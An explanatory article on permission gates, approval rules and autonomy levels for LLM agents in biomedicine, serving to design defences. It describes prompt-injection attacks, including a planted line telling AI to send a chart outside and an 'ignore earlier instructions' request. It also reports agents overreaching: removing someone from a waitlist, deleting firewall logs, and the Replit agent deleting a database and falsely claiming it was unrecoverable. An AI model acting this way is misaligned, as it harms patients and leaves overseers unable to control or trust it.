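# Permissions, human approval and limits of authority for LLM agents in biomedicine

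## What can an LLM agent do in biomedicine, and what can go wrong?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over several steps, calling other software and reacting to the results. In biomedicine, an agent's tools include laboratory robots, research databases and the electronic health record (EHR), where care providers keep patient data and place orders. Commercial products already work this way. In October 2026, Epic, a large American vendor of EHR software, began letting its agents also read information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*).

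An organisation that deploys an agent has to decide what the agent may do and whose approval it needs. The organisation can restrict the data and tools the agent can use, have software check each action before the agent takes it, ask a person to review the work, and keep a record of what happened. Most arrangements combine some of these measures.

### The agent loop

The loop begins with a goal, typed by a person or supplied by a scheduled event. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model this goal, a list of available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model plans the next step and usually makes a tool call, a structured request to a program, such as "list this patient's potassium results since March". The harness runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then makes another call or gives a final answer. Roberts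 and Kowalczyk (2026) write in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, an article for the trade association of EHR vendors, that the cycle ends when the agent completes the task, stops, or passes it to a person.

The model generates the reasoning but can act only through the harness and its tools (Kantor, 2026, *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*). Every action therefore passes through ordinary software, where an engineer can place a check. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* that tools shift part of the safety problem from the model's probabilistic behaviour to access control and validation, which hospitals have long practised. The harness also has to limit steps, time and cost, because an agent without such limits can loop indefinitely (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026, *Externalization in LLM Agents*).

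This arrangement makes a system an agent, and the same model can be used with or without it. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) included systems with features such as looped execution, calls to outside tools or memory across steps, and excluded those that only answer a medical question.

When a patient needs a colonoscopy, a chatbot can draft a message about the referral, and staff can delete the draft if they spot a mistake. In Roberts and Kowalczyk's version of this example, an agent could find the eligible patient, contact them, offer times, book an appointment and send the preparation instructions, involving staff only if it flagged a problem. Somebody might not notice a mistake until the patient is already fasting for the wrong day.

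Errors also spread further in an agent run. Kantor notes that one run can involve hundreds of model outputs that the user never sees, and that a false statement in an early output can carry over into later queries, analyses and orders. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists outputs with side effects and errors that accumulate across tools among the main unsolved problems of agents in general.

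### Three ordinary tasks

A biologist might ask an agent to prepare a plate for PCR, a method that copies DNA until there is enough to detect. The agent writes a short program for a liquid-handling robot, starts the robot and reads its log. In a self-driving laboratory, software then uses the results to choose the next experiment, automated instruments run it, and the cycle repeats. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes LLM agents as an increasingly common interface to the equipment and protocols of such laboratories. It also observes that a false sentence is undesirable, but a wrong command can break equipment, use up scarce material or create a safety hazard.

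A second agent helps the curator of a research database by finding new papers on whether variants of a certain gene cause disease and adding the findings to the database. Searching changes nothing, but adding an entry is a state-changing action, meaning one that alters a record, a device, a sample or a patient's care. Other researchers may build on the entry for years, and its quality depends on what the agent could read. According to Kantor, research agents often rely on abstracts or preprints because they cannot open full articles that their own users have the right to read. An entry based on an abstract can easily omit a qualification that appears only in the full article.

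The third task is drafting an order in a patient's record. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 such tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agent searches laboratory results, notes and current medicines in a copy of an EHR, then creates what the case requires, such as a prescription, referral, scan order or written plan. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. The best of the twelve models tested in spring 2026 completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% consistently across three attempts.

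A real clinic would rarely let those orders go through without a clinician's approval. According to the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), clinical agents usually have read-only access and a few fixed templates for action, and they gather evidence, draft documents and propose steps for a clinician to confirm.

### Where the limits sit

A doctor might ask an agent to adjust one patient's blood pressure medicine, and the agent would then draft an order for the change.

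Before the agent starts, somebody decides which data and tools it can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, it gets only what the present task needs, which here would be one patient's record and a tool that can create a draft but cannot send it to a pharmacy. When the model produces a tool call, a permission gate, which is software outside the model, allows the proposed action, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide. According to Ngo and colleagues, a hospital can make a single tool read-only, confine it to one patient, route it through the existing login system, log every call, and hold any change to the record until a person agrees. They add that the potential harm grows with the scope of the tool's permissions.

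Zhou and colleagues divide human review into three forms. The strictest is approval before an action, where a named person must accept a specific proposed action before it takes effect. For example, the doctor signs for a particular dose of a particular drug for a particular patient. In review after an action, the agent goes ahead and a person inspects the result, as when the database curator checks each evening what the agent added that day. How well this works depends on the chance of undoing a mistake. In escalation, the agent works alone until a rule or its own assessment marks a case as unsuitable for automatic handling. Triggers might include an abnormal kidney result or an irreversible step. Escalation saves the most labour, but nobody reviews a dangerous case that sets off no trigger.

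A clinic can use all three at once and set the amount of autonomy separately for each task and tool. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends monitoring and interruption while the agent works, mandatory approval for decisions, and auditing and reversal afterwards.

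The audit trail covers the whole path. It records, in time order, who or what took each action, on whose authority and with what result. It doesn't prevent any action by itself, but Roberts and Kowalczyk observe that an agent's steps happen too fast for anyone to watch, so the record is the practical means of supervision.

### Four sources of harm

An agent can make mistakes even when its instructions are proper and it is working on the right task. In Liu and colleagues' test, one model reported that a patient was not taking a drug that suppresses stomach acid, although the record listed one. The most common failure in carrying out actions was that the agent wrote the correct order in its note but never created the order. A doctor who read only the note would have assumed that the test or medicine was on its way. A gate can catch some of these errors by comparing the note with the orders,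 or a dose with its safe range. A reviewer who opens the record itself may catch more. Narrow access confines the damage to one patient but does not prevent a wrong dose.

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent mistakes text in the data it reads for an instruction (*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*). *AI Agent Systems* warns that this text can be in a clinical note, a scanned document or a message from a patient. For example, a scanned referral letter could contain a line in tiny print that directs any AI system to send the full chart to an outside address. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models, and their injections succeeded in 94.4% of trials. Some of the resulting advice recommended taking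 drugs that cause birth defects, such as thalidomide, during pregnancy. The experiment tested only advice, so it doesn't measure how often an agent that can act would carry out an injected instruction.

Limiting an agent's access is probably the best defence against injection, since an agent with no tool for sending messages cannot send a patient's chart, whatever instructions are planted in a letter it reads. A gate also helps, because it can block an action regardless of what prompted it. Human approval works if the person sees the actual recipient and attachment. A summary written by the agent is a poor substitute, because the planted text may have shaped it too.

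Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the person or body behind the agent authorised, even if the software permitted it. It can happen without an attacker. In a case from August 2026, a customer asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant reserved them further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). An agent booking an MRI appointment could similarly remove another patient from a waiting list.

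A gate that works from a list of prohibitions blocks only what somebody thought to prohibit, and nobody writes down every unwelcome way to get an appointment. Bounded authority fixes in advance the task, data, actions, amounts and time that the agent may use. This avoids some of the problem by permitting a short list of actions and blocking the rest. An agent allowed to change only its own patient's bookings could not have freed a place by changing someone else's. Human approval also helps if the request shows the side effects as well as the result.

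In misuse, the harmful request comes from the person instructing the agent. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, even though the insider isn't authorised to delete them. In a hospital, a receptionist might ask an agent with access to every chart to summarise a neighbour's. A user might also tell the agent to ignore earlier instructions and list all patients with HIV. Some writers call this direct prompt injection, but the remedies are those for misuse because the user is the attacker.

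Approval by the person who made the request is useless in such cases. The approval gate has to check the requester's rights as well as the agent's, and a sensitive action needs approval from a second person. The audit trail also needs protection, and the same guidance advises keeping agents where they cannot write to the logs.

A deleted record looks the same whichever of the four sources caused the deletion. To tell a mistake from a planted instruction, an investigator needs the original request and the material the agent read, as well as the final action.

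### Why biomedicine is a hard case

A curator can restore yesterday's version of a database entry, but some of these effects cannot be undone, such as a robot using up a biopsy sample or a patient swallowing a dose. Roberts and Kowalczyk think the sensible early uses are administrative, such as referral intake and insurers' advance approval of treatment, partly because many of the steps are reversible. But they warn that if nobody reviewed the agent's submission to the insurer, a refusal may arrive a week later with no one clearly responsible for it, and the care team may learn of it too late to act.

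Patient data are private, so an agent can do harm just by reading them. Read-only access prevents changes to a record but not disclosure of its contents. Xu and colleagues stress that privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe apply to an agent's use of the data. Restricting access too tightly can also harm patients. *AI Agent Systems* notes that missing an allergy or a key laboratory result can hurt a patient more than a wrong sentence would. An agent that cannot open the allergy list will miss the allergy. Applying least privilege in a clinic therefore takes clinical judgement about what the task needs.

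Laboratory software has only partial information about what is physically there. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot common in academic laboratories, which ships without a sensor to detect whether it has drawn up or released liquid. Its log therefore does not record a missing tip, an air bubble or an incomplete dispense. A program can also run without errors and still make the experiment worthless, for example by using the same tip for a DNA sample and then for the control well that should contain no DNA. The team collected eleven supposedly correct protocols from the manufacturer's tutorials and library, and two of them reused tips in a way that broke the rules of the experiment.

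*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) distinguishes explicit failures, where a device reports an error, from implicit ones, where it keeps running although its calibration has lapsed or drifted. A scientist at the bench might notice an implicit failure, but a remote scientist has only logs, dashboards and a few sensor readings. Cameras help somewhat, though in Setty and colleagues' live demonstration the default camera system caught three of five partial dispenses of red dye and none of five with water, which is transparent. A gate can therefore allow a correct command, and the audit trail can record that the robot completed it, while the well holds half the intended volume.

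## Which actions may an agent take alone, and which need approval?

The simplest rule lets an agent read whatever its task needs but requires approval before it changes anything. Under it, a clinician has to approve a corrected spelling as well as a chemotherapy order, while the agent can open a psychiatric history without asking anyone. Several groups have proposed finer rules. Most let an agent look things up and prepare drafts alone, but require a clinician to approve each order or medication change. They differ on whether messages to patients, administrative submissions and routine tests need approval.

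The steps in even a small job can differ in whether they need approval. For example, a patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and needs a regular blood test to check the dose. An agent notices that the test is overdue, drafts an order, places it and messages the patient to come in. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) describe a hypothetical warfarin agent that watches results and alerts staff, and they would require a person's consent before any change of dose. Ordering an overdue test is a less obvious case, because a blood test is cheap and nearly harmless but still a clinical order.

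### Five levels of authority

In November 2026 Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed a five-level gradient. The level depends mainly on who has authority to carry out an action and whether a person authorises each case. For the warfarin patient, the levels might look like this:

- **A0, informational support.** The agent shows that the last test was ten weeks ago.
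- **A1, advisory decision support.** The agent recommends repeating the test.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** The agent prepares an order, which goes to the laboratory once a clinician approves it.
- **A3, bounded delegated action.** The agent places the order itself, within limits that somebody set beforehand, such as this test only and at most once a month.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management.** The agent runs the patient's monitoring over time and changes how often to test as results come in.

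The step from A1 to A2 is the "action-enablement boundary", where the agent starts to prepare something executable. At A1, a clinician who agrees with the advice still has to write the order, and may notice while doing so that the patient had the test last week at another hospital. At A2, the clinician only has to click to approve a prepared order. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) points out that turning an AI's advice into orders by hand adds to clinicians' workload and risks copying errors. But writing the order also gives the clinician another chance to notice a problem, so Liu and Liu require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

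The "delegation boundary" lies between A2 and A3. Above it, an action takes effect without anyone authorising that particular case. A person has still made the decision, but in advance and for a whole class of cases.

It can be hard to tell which side of this boundary a system is on. Suppose the agent places the order after two hours unless the doctor objects. The doctor's name is on the order, and the doctor could have stopped it. But according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft Utah law of November 2026 counts review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific person before that person receives it, and has authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample doesn't qualify, nor does review by a clinician with too many outputs to judge each one. The two-hour arrangement wouldn't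 qualify either, so it looks like A3, even if the vendor describes it as supervised.

The draft sorts systems into three classes. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action without a provider's decision, a "directive" one follows an approved written protocol and acts before review, and an "integrated autonomous" one diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Utah would permit the last two only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one covering an existing prescription-renewal pilot.

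Other writers also see the important change as the step from proposing an action to taking it. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that drafting a set of orders and placing an order are not equivalent forms of agency. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the move from advice to delegated execution at level 3 of its scale, where safety and accountability requirements begin to intensify.

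### Why the product has no single level

Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action in a clinic's workflow. The warfarin agent is at A0 when it displays a date and at A2 when it prepares an order. If it also sends reminders by itself, that part of its work is at A3, which a single label for the whole product would not show.

The same action can also have different levels in different clinics. One clinic may require a doctor to approve the draft order, while an administrator at another may have switched on automatic release for routine blood tests. Both clinics use the same model and software, so a certificate the vendor obtained for the product would not show the difference.

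Classifying by product is simpler, and some organisations do it. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) sorts clinical AI tools into four levels and finds most commercial products at the lower two, assistive and semi-autonomous. That is useful for describing a market, but a hospital setting permissions needs more detail. Getting it takes more work, since an agent with thirty tools may need dozens of separate classifications. Liu and Liu themselves list the implementation burden among the things independent researchers still have to evaluate.

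*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) sorts patient cases rather than actions, using delegation criteria to determine which cases the AI may handle alone. A patient with years of steady warfarin results might qualify, while one who bled last month would not. The two approaches can be combined fairly easily, because the limits on an A3 action can specify which patients it covers.

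### Writing the permission down, and justifying it

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists each have a scope of practice, which is what their licence allows them to do. Liu and Liu adapt this into an "automation scope of practice", a record of what the system may do and under which conditions. In the overdue test example, the record might permit one named test for adults already on warfarin at this clinic, while the feed of laboratory results is working. It could also forbid the agent to change the dose.

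The "autonomy safety case" sets out the reasons for giving an agent permission to act alone. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Liu and Liu's version links the agent's authority to evidence from the particular deployment and states the remaining risks. A clinic that wanted its agent to order overdue tests without approval could report how often clinicians there had corrected its draft orders and which errors they had caught. A high score on medical exam questions would be weak evidence because it is a poor measure of whether the agent finds tests a patient has had elsewhere.

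Liu and Liu propose withholding an action, moving it to a lower level or suspending it when the conditions that support it fail. If the feed of results fails, for instance, the agent may no longer be able to tell whether a test is overdue. The clinic could then return the agent to A2 and have clinicians approve its drafts until the feed recovers.

Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reported that an October 2026 framework from the American Medical Association similarly requires agents to earn clinical authority through evidence. There is less agreement on whether agents should be given more authority. PHTI argues that medicine will get the full value of AI only by moving towards supervised and full autonomy. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. The warfarin case lends some support to both views, because an order left unsigned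 for a week does the patient no good, but a clinic could also fix that by having a nurse sign orders.

### Scales based on harm and on capability

The gradient describes authority and leaves open how bad a mistake would be. In their survey of healthcare agents, Xu and colleagues sort uses into four risk tiers by the severity and directness of possible harm:

- **R0, administrative and operational.** Errors mainly disrupt work or cause compliance, privacy or logistical harm.
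- **R1, patient-facing information.** Errors may misinform patients without directly driving a clinical decision.
- **R2, clinical decision support.** Errors may influence diagnosis, triage or treatment, even if a clinician signs off.
- **R3, direct or time-critical action.** Errors may cause immediate harm.

The worst harm a workflow could plausibly do determines its tier. Xu and colleagues combine the tiers with their own autonomy scale, which uses the letter A for its levels, as Liu and Liu's gradient does. On Xu and colleagues' scale, an A0 agent only suggests, an A1 agent drafts for sign-off, an A2 agent executes through gates, and an A3 agent completes tasks without step-by-step approval. A draft order awaiting a signature is A1 in their survey but A2 in Liu and Liu's gradient. The survey's A2 also includes both actions that a person authorises and actions that an automatic policy check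 releases, so it covers both sides of the delegation boundary. A hospital has to ask which scale a vendor is using when the vendor describes an agent as "A2".

It still helps to judge the harm a mistake could cause separately from the agent's autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation of consent for a trial participant. The same tool could write both with the same autonomy, but a mistake in the consent explanation might lead somebody to join a trial they had misunderstood.

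The weak point of the survey's harm tiers is R0, the lowest. It includes privacy harm, so an agent that exposed a patient's HIV status through an administrative error could be rated R0. The survey also rates hospital automation as R0 in harm and A2 in autonomy, but its recommended controls for A2 agents cover only R1 to R3, so they leave out administrative agents that carry out actions.

Ye and colleagues built their scale to decide how to test medical language models. At L0 a model explains what an MRI scan is, at L1 it extracts the medicines from a discharge note, and at L2 it recommends whether a particular patient should have a scan. At L3 an agent gathers earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for a clinician to sign. The scale ends at L3, although Ye and colleagues expect that later systems could carry out low-risk steps that an institution has approved in advance. The scale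 can help a hospital choose which evidence to ask for, but it offers little help in deciding which actions to delegate.

### Can anyone undo it?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies tool calls by what it would take to recover from them. Its five classes are labelled R0 to R4, which overlaps with the labels of another scheme. R0 covers calls that only read. R1 covers calls after which the agent's side can restore the earlier state exactly, and R2 covers those where a remedy leaves a limited difference that the agent's side accepts. A destructive change inside a closed system is R3 by default. R4 covers the least recoverable calls, including any that deliver content to outsiders, and calls that the software doesn't recognise.

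An agent's change can be completely undone only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An audit trail may meet only the first of these conditions.

Restoring an old copy can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files and small databases, restoring the saved version erased work that someone else had added after the agent's change. If a clinic undid an agent's chart edit by restoring yesterday's version, it could lose an allergy that a nurse entered this morning.

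Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the error. For AI that acts physically on patients, Liu and Liu's *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026) uses a wider test called recoverability, which is whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and keep its consequences within bounds. The same test would suit laboratory robots, because a half-filled well may go unnoticed until the sample is gone.

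*Agentic Safety and Guardrails (2026)*, a chapter of a governance handbook for academic hospitals, matches kinds of action directly to kinds of approval. The table below applies its rules and the four scales to the overdue test. These sources did not rate this example, so the entries are interpretations of their definitions.

| What the agent does | Liu and Liu: authority | Xu and colleagues: harm | Ye and colleagues: capability | Waghmare and Sufi: recovery | *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*: approval |
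|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the overdue test | A0, or A1 if it recommends the test | R2 | L1, or L2 if it recommends the test | R0 | None |
| Drafts the order | A2 | R2 | L3 | R1 | No rule given |
| Places the order without asking | A3 | R2, or R3 if the test is urgent | Beyond L3 | R2 while the clinic can cancel it, R4 if it goes to an outside laboratory | A clinician approves each order |
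| Messages the patient without asking | A3 | R1 | Beyond L3 | R4 | A clinician approves the draft |

Letting an agent identify a missing test is uncontroversial, and *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* lists this among the low-risk tasks that may run automatically. There is less agreement on whether the agent may also order the test. The handbook calls for approval every time, whereas a clinic following Liu and Liu could delegate ordering to the agent after making a safety case.

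Harm and reversibility conflict most over the message, which is the least harmful of the four steps but the hardest to undo, because a patient can't unread it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly rates drafts as fully reversible and communication with outsiders as hard to reverse. Whether this matters depends on what the message contains. A reminder about a routine blood test does little damage if it is sent by mistake, but one that names an HIV test and goes to an account the whole family reads could do serious damage. A fixed template that never names the test would remove most of that risk, and would probably be a better safeguard than asking a clinician to approve every reminder.

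### An insurance request that nobody checked

In the United States, insurers often have to approve a treatment before paying for it. An agent can read the chart, compare it with the insurer's criteria and submit the request. Whether it may do so without a clinician looking at the case depends on which of the main criteria for sorting actions is used.

Judged by the severity of direct harm, the request is paperwork that would probably fall in Xu and colleagues' R0, and a hospital might reasonably let the agent send it without approval. Judged by reversibility, it is R4 because it sends clinical information to an outside company, and Waghmare and Sufi's software would ask a person first by default. The sensitivity of the data varies by patient. A request for a knee scan may reveal little, but one for psychiatric treatment can reveal a lot, especially if the agent attaches the whole chart when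 the insurer needs two pages.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* also considers the delay before anyone discovers an error, by which time the mistake is already in the insurer's system. The handbook notes that a federal rule gives insurers 72 hours to answer urgent requests and seven days to answer standard ones, so a wrong diagnosis code could lead to the late refusal that Roberts and Kowalczyk warn about. The clinic can submit a corrected request, but the patient has already waited a week.

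The handbook nevertheless makes human approval optional for low-risk requests, as long as the hospital reviews the arrangement periodically and can shut the agent off. This seems to conflict with the handbook's own conditions for reviewing actions afterwards, which are that the actions are readily reversible, that there are too many to review individually, and that monitoring catches unusual ones before they cause harm. Insurance requests may well be too numerous, but it is doubtful that they meet the other two conditions unless the hospital defines "low-risk" narrowly and compares each request with the chart on the same day.

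Some of the disagreement disappears if each criterion is used to decide a different question. Data sensitivity should determine what the agent can open and attach, because approval of the finished request comes too late to stop the agent from reading the chart. Severity should guide how much evidence a hospital requires before it delegates an action. If an action is irreversible, someone has to check it beforehand, and if errors are slow to surface, someone has to look for them. Waghmare and Sufi say explicitly that reversibility does not replace severity, because an action that someone can later correct may still cause serious harm in the meantime.

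A hospital could instead require approval whenever any one criterion would require it, but staff would have to review almost every action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that too many prompts lead people to click "approve" by reflex. It proposes sorting actions by reversibility and impact, but acknowledges that very fine categories become a burden to maintain.

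### How much testing the schemes have had

All of these schemes are proposals. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should increase as systems become more autonomous, or what level of review remains meaningful. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a qualitative study, found that people working on healthcare AI disagree about what "agentic" means, which makes rules for agentic systems hard to apply.

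At a minimum, two people using the same scale should reach the same answer. Liu and Liu showed how their gradient works by applying it to documented systems and invented scenarios, but they did not measure agreement between users. Waghmare and Sufi came closer to testing this. Sufi reviewed a sample of tools from their registry and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry's draft class and 67 were higher. The review was not independent, since Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Some of the mismatch arose because the rules did not make clear whether to count the notifications that a change sends out as a side effect. The same question would come up often in a hospital, where one new order can alert several people.

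Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two general benchmarks, some of which contained planted instructions. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their software would have paused all 29 actions for approval, compared with 18 under a plain rule of asking before any change. It would have paused the other 11 because it treats web browsing as a possible way for data to leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the plain rule. No person saw the 29 actions during the replay, so we don't know whether a reviewer would have refused them.

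There is even less clinical evidence. Xu and colleagues reviewed 223 studies, of which six were pilot deployments and six were prospective studies with real patients. They found no fully autonomous deployment. Their search ended in October 2025, so it does not cover Utah's 2026 prescribing pilots.

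## How does a permission gate work?

A permission gate prevents an agent from placing an order without a clinician's approval when that approval is required. It receives each tool call after the model has written it and before the tool runs. For the overdue warfarin test, the call might name a tool for creating laboratory orders and give a patient identifier, a test, a laboratory and a priority. Nothing has changed in the hospital's systems when the gate receives this call.

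### From tool call to decision

The gate first reads the identities of the agent and the person it works for from the login session, because the model could write any name into a call. It then checks whether the agent's role includes the requested tool. Next it checks the arguments, for example whether the patient exists and whether the test is on the permitted list. It also queries the hospital's record for the current state, such as whether the patient still takes warfarin and whether anyone has already ordered the test.

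*Agentao* (2026) describes a gate as a function of the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy in force. The function has three possible results: allow the call, ask a person, or refuse. The condition for allowing a call looks like this, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

> allow ⇔ (the tool is in the role's list) ∧ (the arguments meet the constraints) ∧ (the preconditions hold now) ∧ (the action is low-risk ∨ it carries a valid approval)

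If any of the first three conditions fails, the gate refuses the call. If only the last one fails, the gate holds the call for a person to approve or reject. A doctor's approval therefore cannot let the agent use a tool outside its role or order a test the patient no longer needs.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind built in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The gate allows a call if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the check itself ran without errors. The last condition matters because, if the laboratory system is down, a search for pending tests may come back empty, which looks the same as "no test is pending". A gate that "fails closed" refuses the call when data are missing.

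Some preconditions depend on what the agent has already done. A rule might require the agent to read the patient's current medicines before changing one of them, so the gate has to keep its own history of calls. Sankar and colleagues' gate records each call before the tool runs and adds the result afterwards, so a record of the call remains if the connection breaks in between.

The gate was tested with five models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the written rules forbade, and with it they carried out none. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate refused calls without giving a reason. When it named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, the share was 70.9%, which is not a statistically significant drop from 72.7%. The explanations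 also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. In a clinic, a refusal with the reason "this test is already pending" would probably prevent many pointless retries.

### Why the check sits outside the model

The alternative to a permission gate is to write the rule into the model's instructions. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, recounts how this failed in July 2025 on Replit, a platform for building software with AI. The user had repeatedly told an agent to make no changes, but the agent still had working credentials for the live database. It ran a command that deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then falsely reported that nobody could restore them.

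*Before the Tool Call* (2026) places the check in a hook, a point where the harness stops before it runs any tool and waits for a policy decision. Text planted in a document may cause the model to request a call, but the call still goes through the hook. The model also cannot supply the evidence for the decision. If a scanned letter contains the sentence "Dr Patel has approved this order", the model may treat it as true, but a gate like Sankar and colleagues' accepts an approval only from a separate record that the agent cannot write to.

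*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested several defences on two small open models, with 156 attacks on each model for each defence. The strictest gate limited the agent to what the user's task required. The models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the gate let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. A warning in the instructions reduced how often the smaller model obeyed the attacker from 67% to 65%, and the larger model from 86% to 55%.

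Another defence marked untrusted text and added a language model to detect attacks. It did much better than the warning, reducing obedience to 12% and 0%. For the larger model, that is better than the gate, but the attacks were fixed in advance. Aljumaily and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted their methods broke 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. An attacker can keep rewording a message until a detector misses it, but rewording doesn't affect a comparison between two patient identifiers.

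The gate protects only the routes that pass through it. If an agent can run general computer commands and finds a password for the laboratory system, it could write a script that contacts the system directly, and the gate would receive only a request to run a script. Sankar and colleagues' gate refused such commands because it could not determine their effects. Refusing them is safe but rules out much of what makes an agent useful for data analysis, so a research group may prefer to let the agent run scripts on an isolated computer that holds no passwords.

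### Written rules and a second model as judge

A written rule always gives the same answer for the same input, and a pharmacist or laboratory manager can read and test it. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) uses 11 such rules. Among other things, they check that every source the agent cites exists, belongs to the same patient and examination, and is the current version unless the agent marks it as historical. Rules like these can catch a report that cites another patient's scan, but not a sentence that overstates what the right scan shows.

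The study's fullest set-up adds a second language model to review every change that has passed the rules. The model reads the proposed action, the sources and the task. Running it after the rules is sensible because it can then block further actions but cannot approve one that a rule has refused.

Some products rely much more heavily on a judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a coding agent that replaces approval prompts with a classifier, a model that sorts each tool call as acceptable or unacceptable. gu-log (2026) reports the figures that Anthropic published in March 2026. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of those cases, so the second stage removed most of the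 false alarms but also let through more of the bad actions.

A 17% miss rate may be tolerable for code edits that a programmer can undo, but it would be far too high for drug orders. The 52 cases are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or the agent lacks context about its surroundings.

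*PolicyGuide* (2026) combines the two methods. A model decides whether confirmed facts satisfy the prerequisites for a change, and ordinary software blocks the tool until the model decides they do. The agent can't get round the block, but the software will lift it if the model wrongly decides the prerequisites are met. Models can also object to actions that are allowed. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a language model wrongly flagged 18 activations of mobile roaming as violations, although the gate had allowed them because the phone line was abroad. A rule is the better choice when a database can settle the question, such as whether a test is pending, but rules handle questions about meaning badly, so a model's judgement is worth having for those.

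### Tying an approval to one exact action

The fourth condition in the formula depends on what the doctor approved. "Yes, order the blood test" could cover several patients, tests and dates. The gate therefore ties the approval to the exact contents of one order using a digest, a short code that a program calculates from those contents. The same contents always give the same digest, while changing one character gives a different one. With a modern method, nobody can in practice construct a different order with the same digest.

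Suppose the agent drafts an order for a clotting test for patient 40718 at 10:00. The order meets the first three conditions but needs approval, so the gate holds it. The gate looks up the patient and shows the doctor the patient's name and date of birth, the test and the laboratory. It also calculates the digest of the order, say 8C41. The doctor approves at 10:02. The gate stores the digest, the doctor's identity, an expiry time of 10:17, and a random number that limits the approval to one use. The 15-minute lifetime follows UT Austin's example, and a clinic might choose a different one.

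The agent then loses its connection, rebuilds the order from its notes and enters the wrong patient number, 40781. The agent's role still includes the tool, so the role check passes. Patient 40781 exists, also takes warfarin and has no test pending, so the arguments and preconditions pass too. But the gate recalculates the digest from the order it is about to send and gets 27F0, which doesn't match any order the doctor approved. The gate holds the order and requests approval again, showing the other patient's name on the screen. If the stored approval had read only "clotting test approved", the order would have gone through for the wrong patient.

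The test for a valid approval is therefore:

> valid ⇔ (digest of the order now = digest of the approved order) ∧ (the approval has not expired) ∧ (nobody has used it) ∧ (the approver had the right to give it)

A matching digest shows only that the order hasn't changed. If a colleague orders the same test at 10:05, the first order keeps its digest but is no longer needed, so the gate has to repeat the precondition check just before it acts. Sankar and colleagues handle this by also tying the approval to a version of the facts the decision depends on. Tying it to the entire chart would be impractical, because a nurse entering a temperature would cancel the approval.

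The digest doesn't help either if the identifier was already wrong when the doctor approved it, because the gate would then carry out the mistake. The reason for showing a name and date of birth taken from the record is that a doctor is unlikely to notice two swapped digits, and the agent's own summary may repeat the error.

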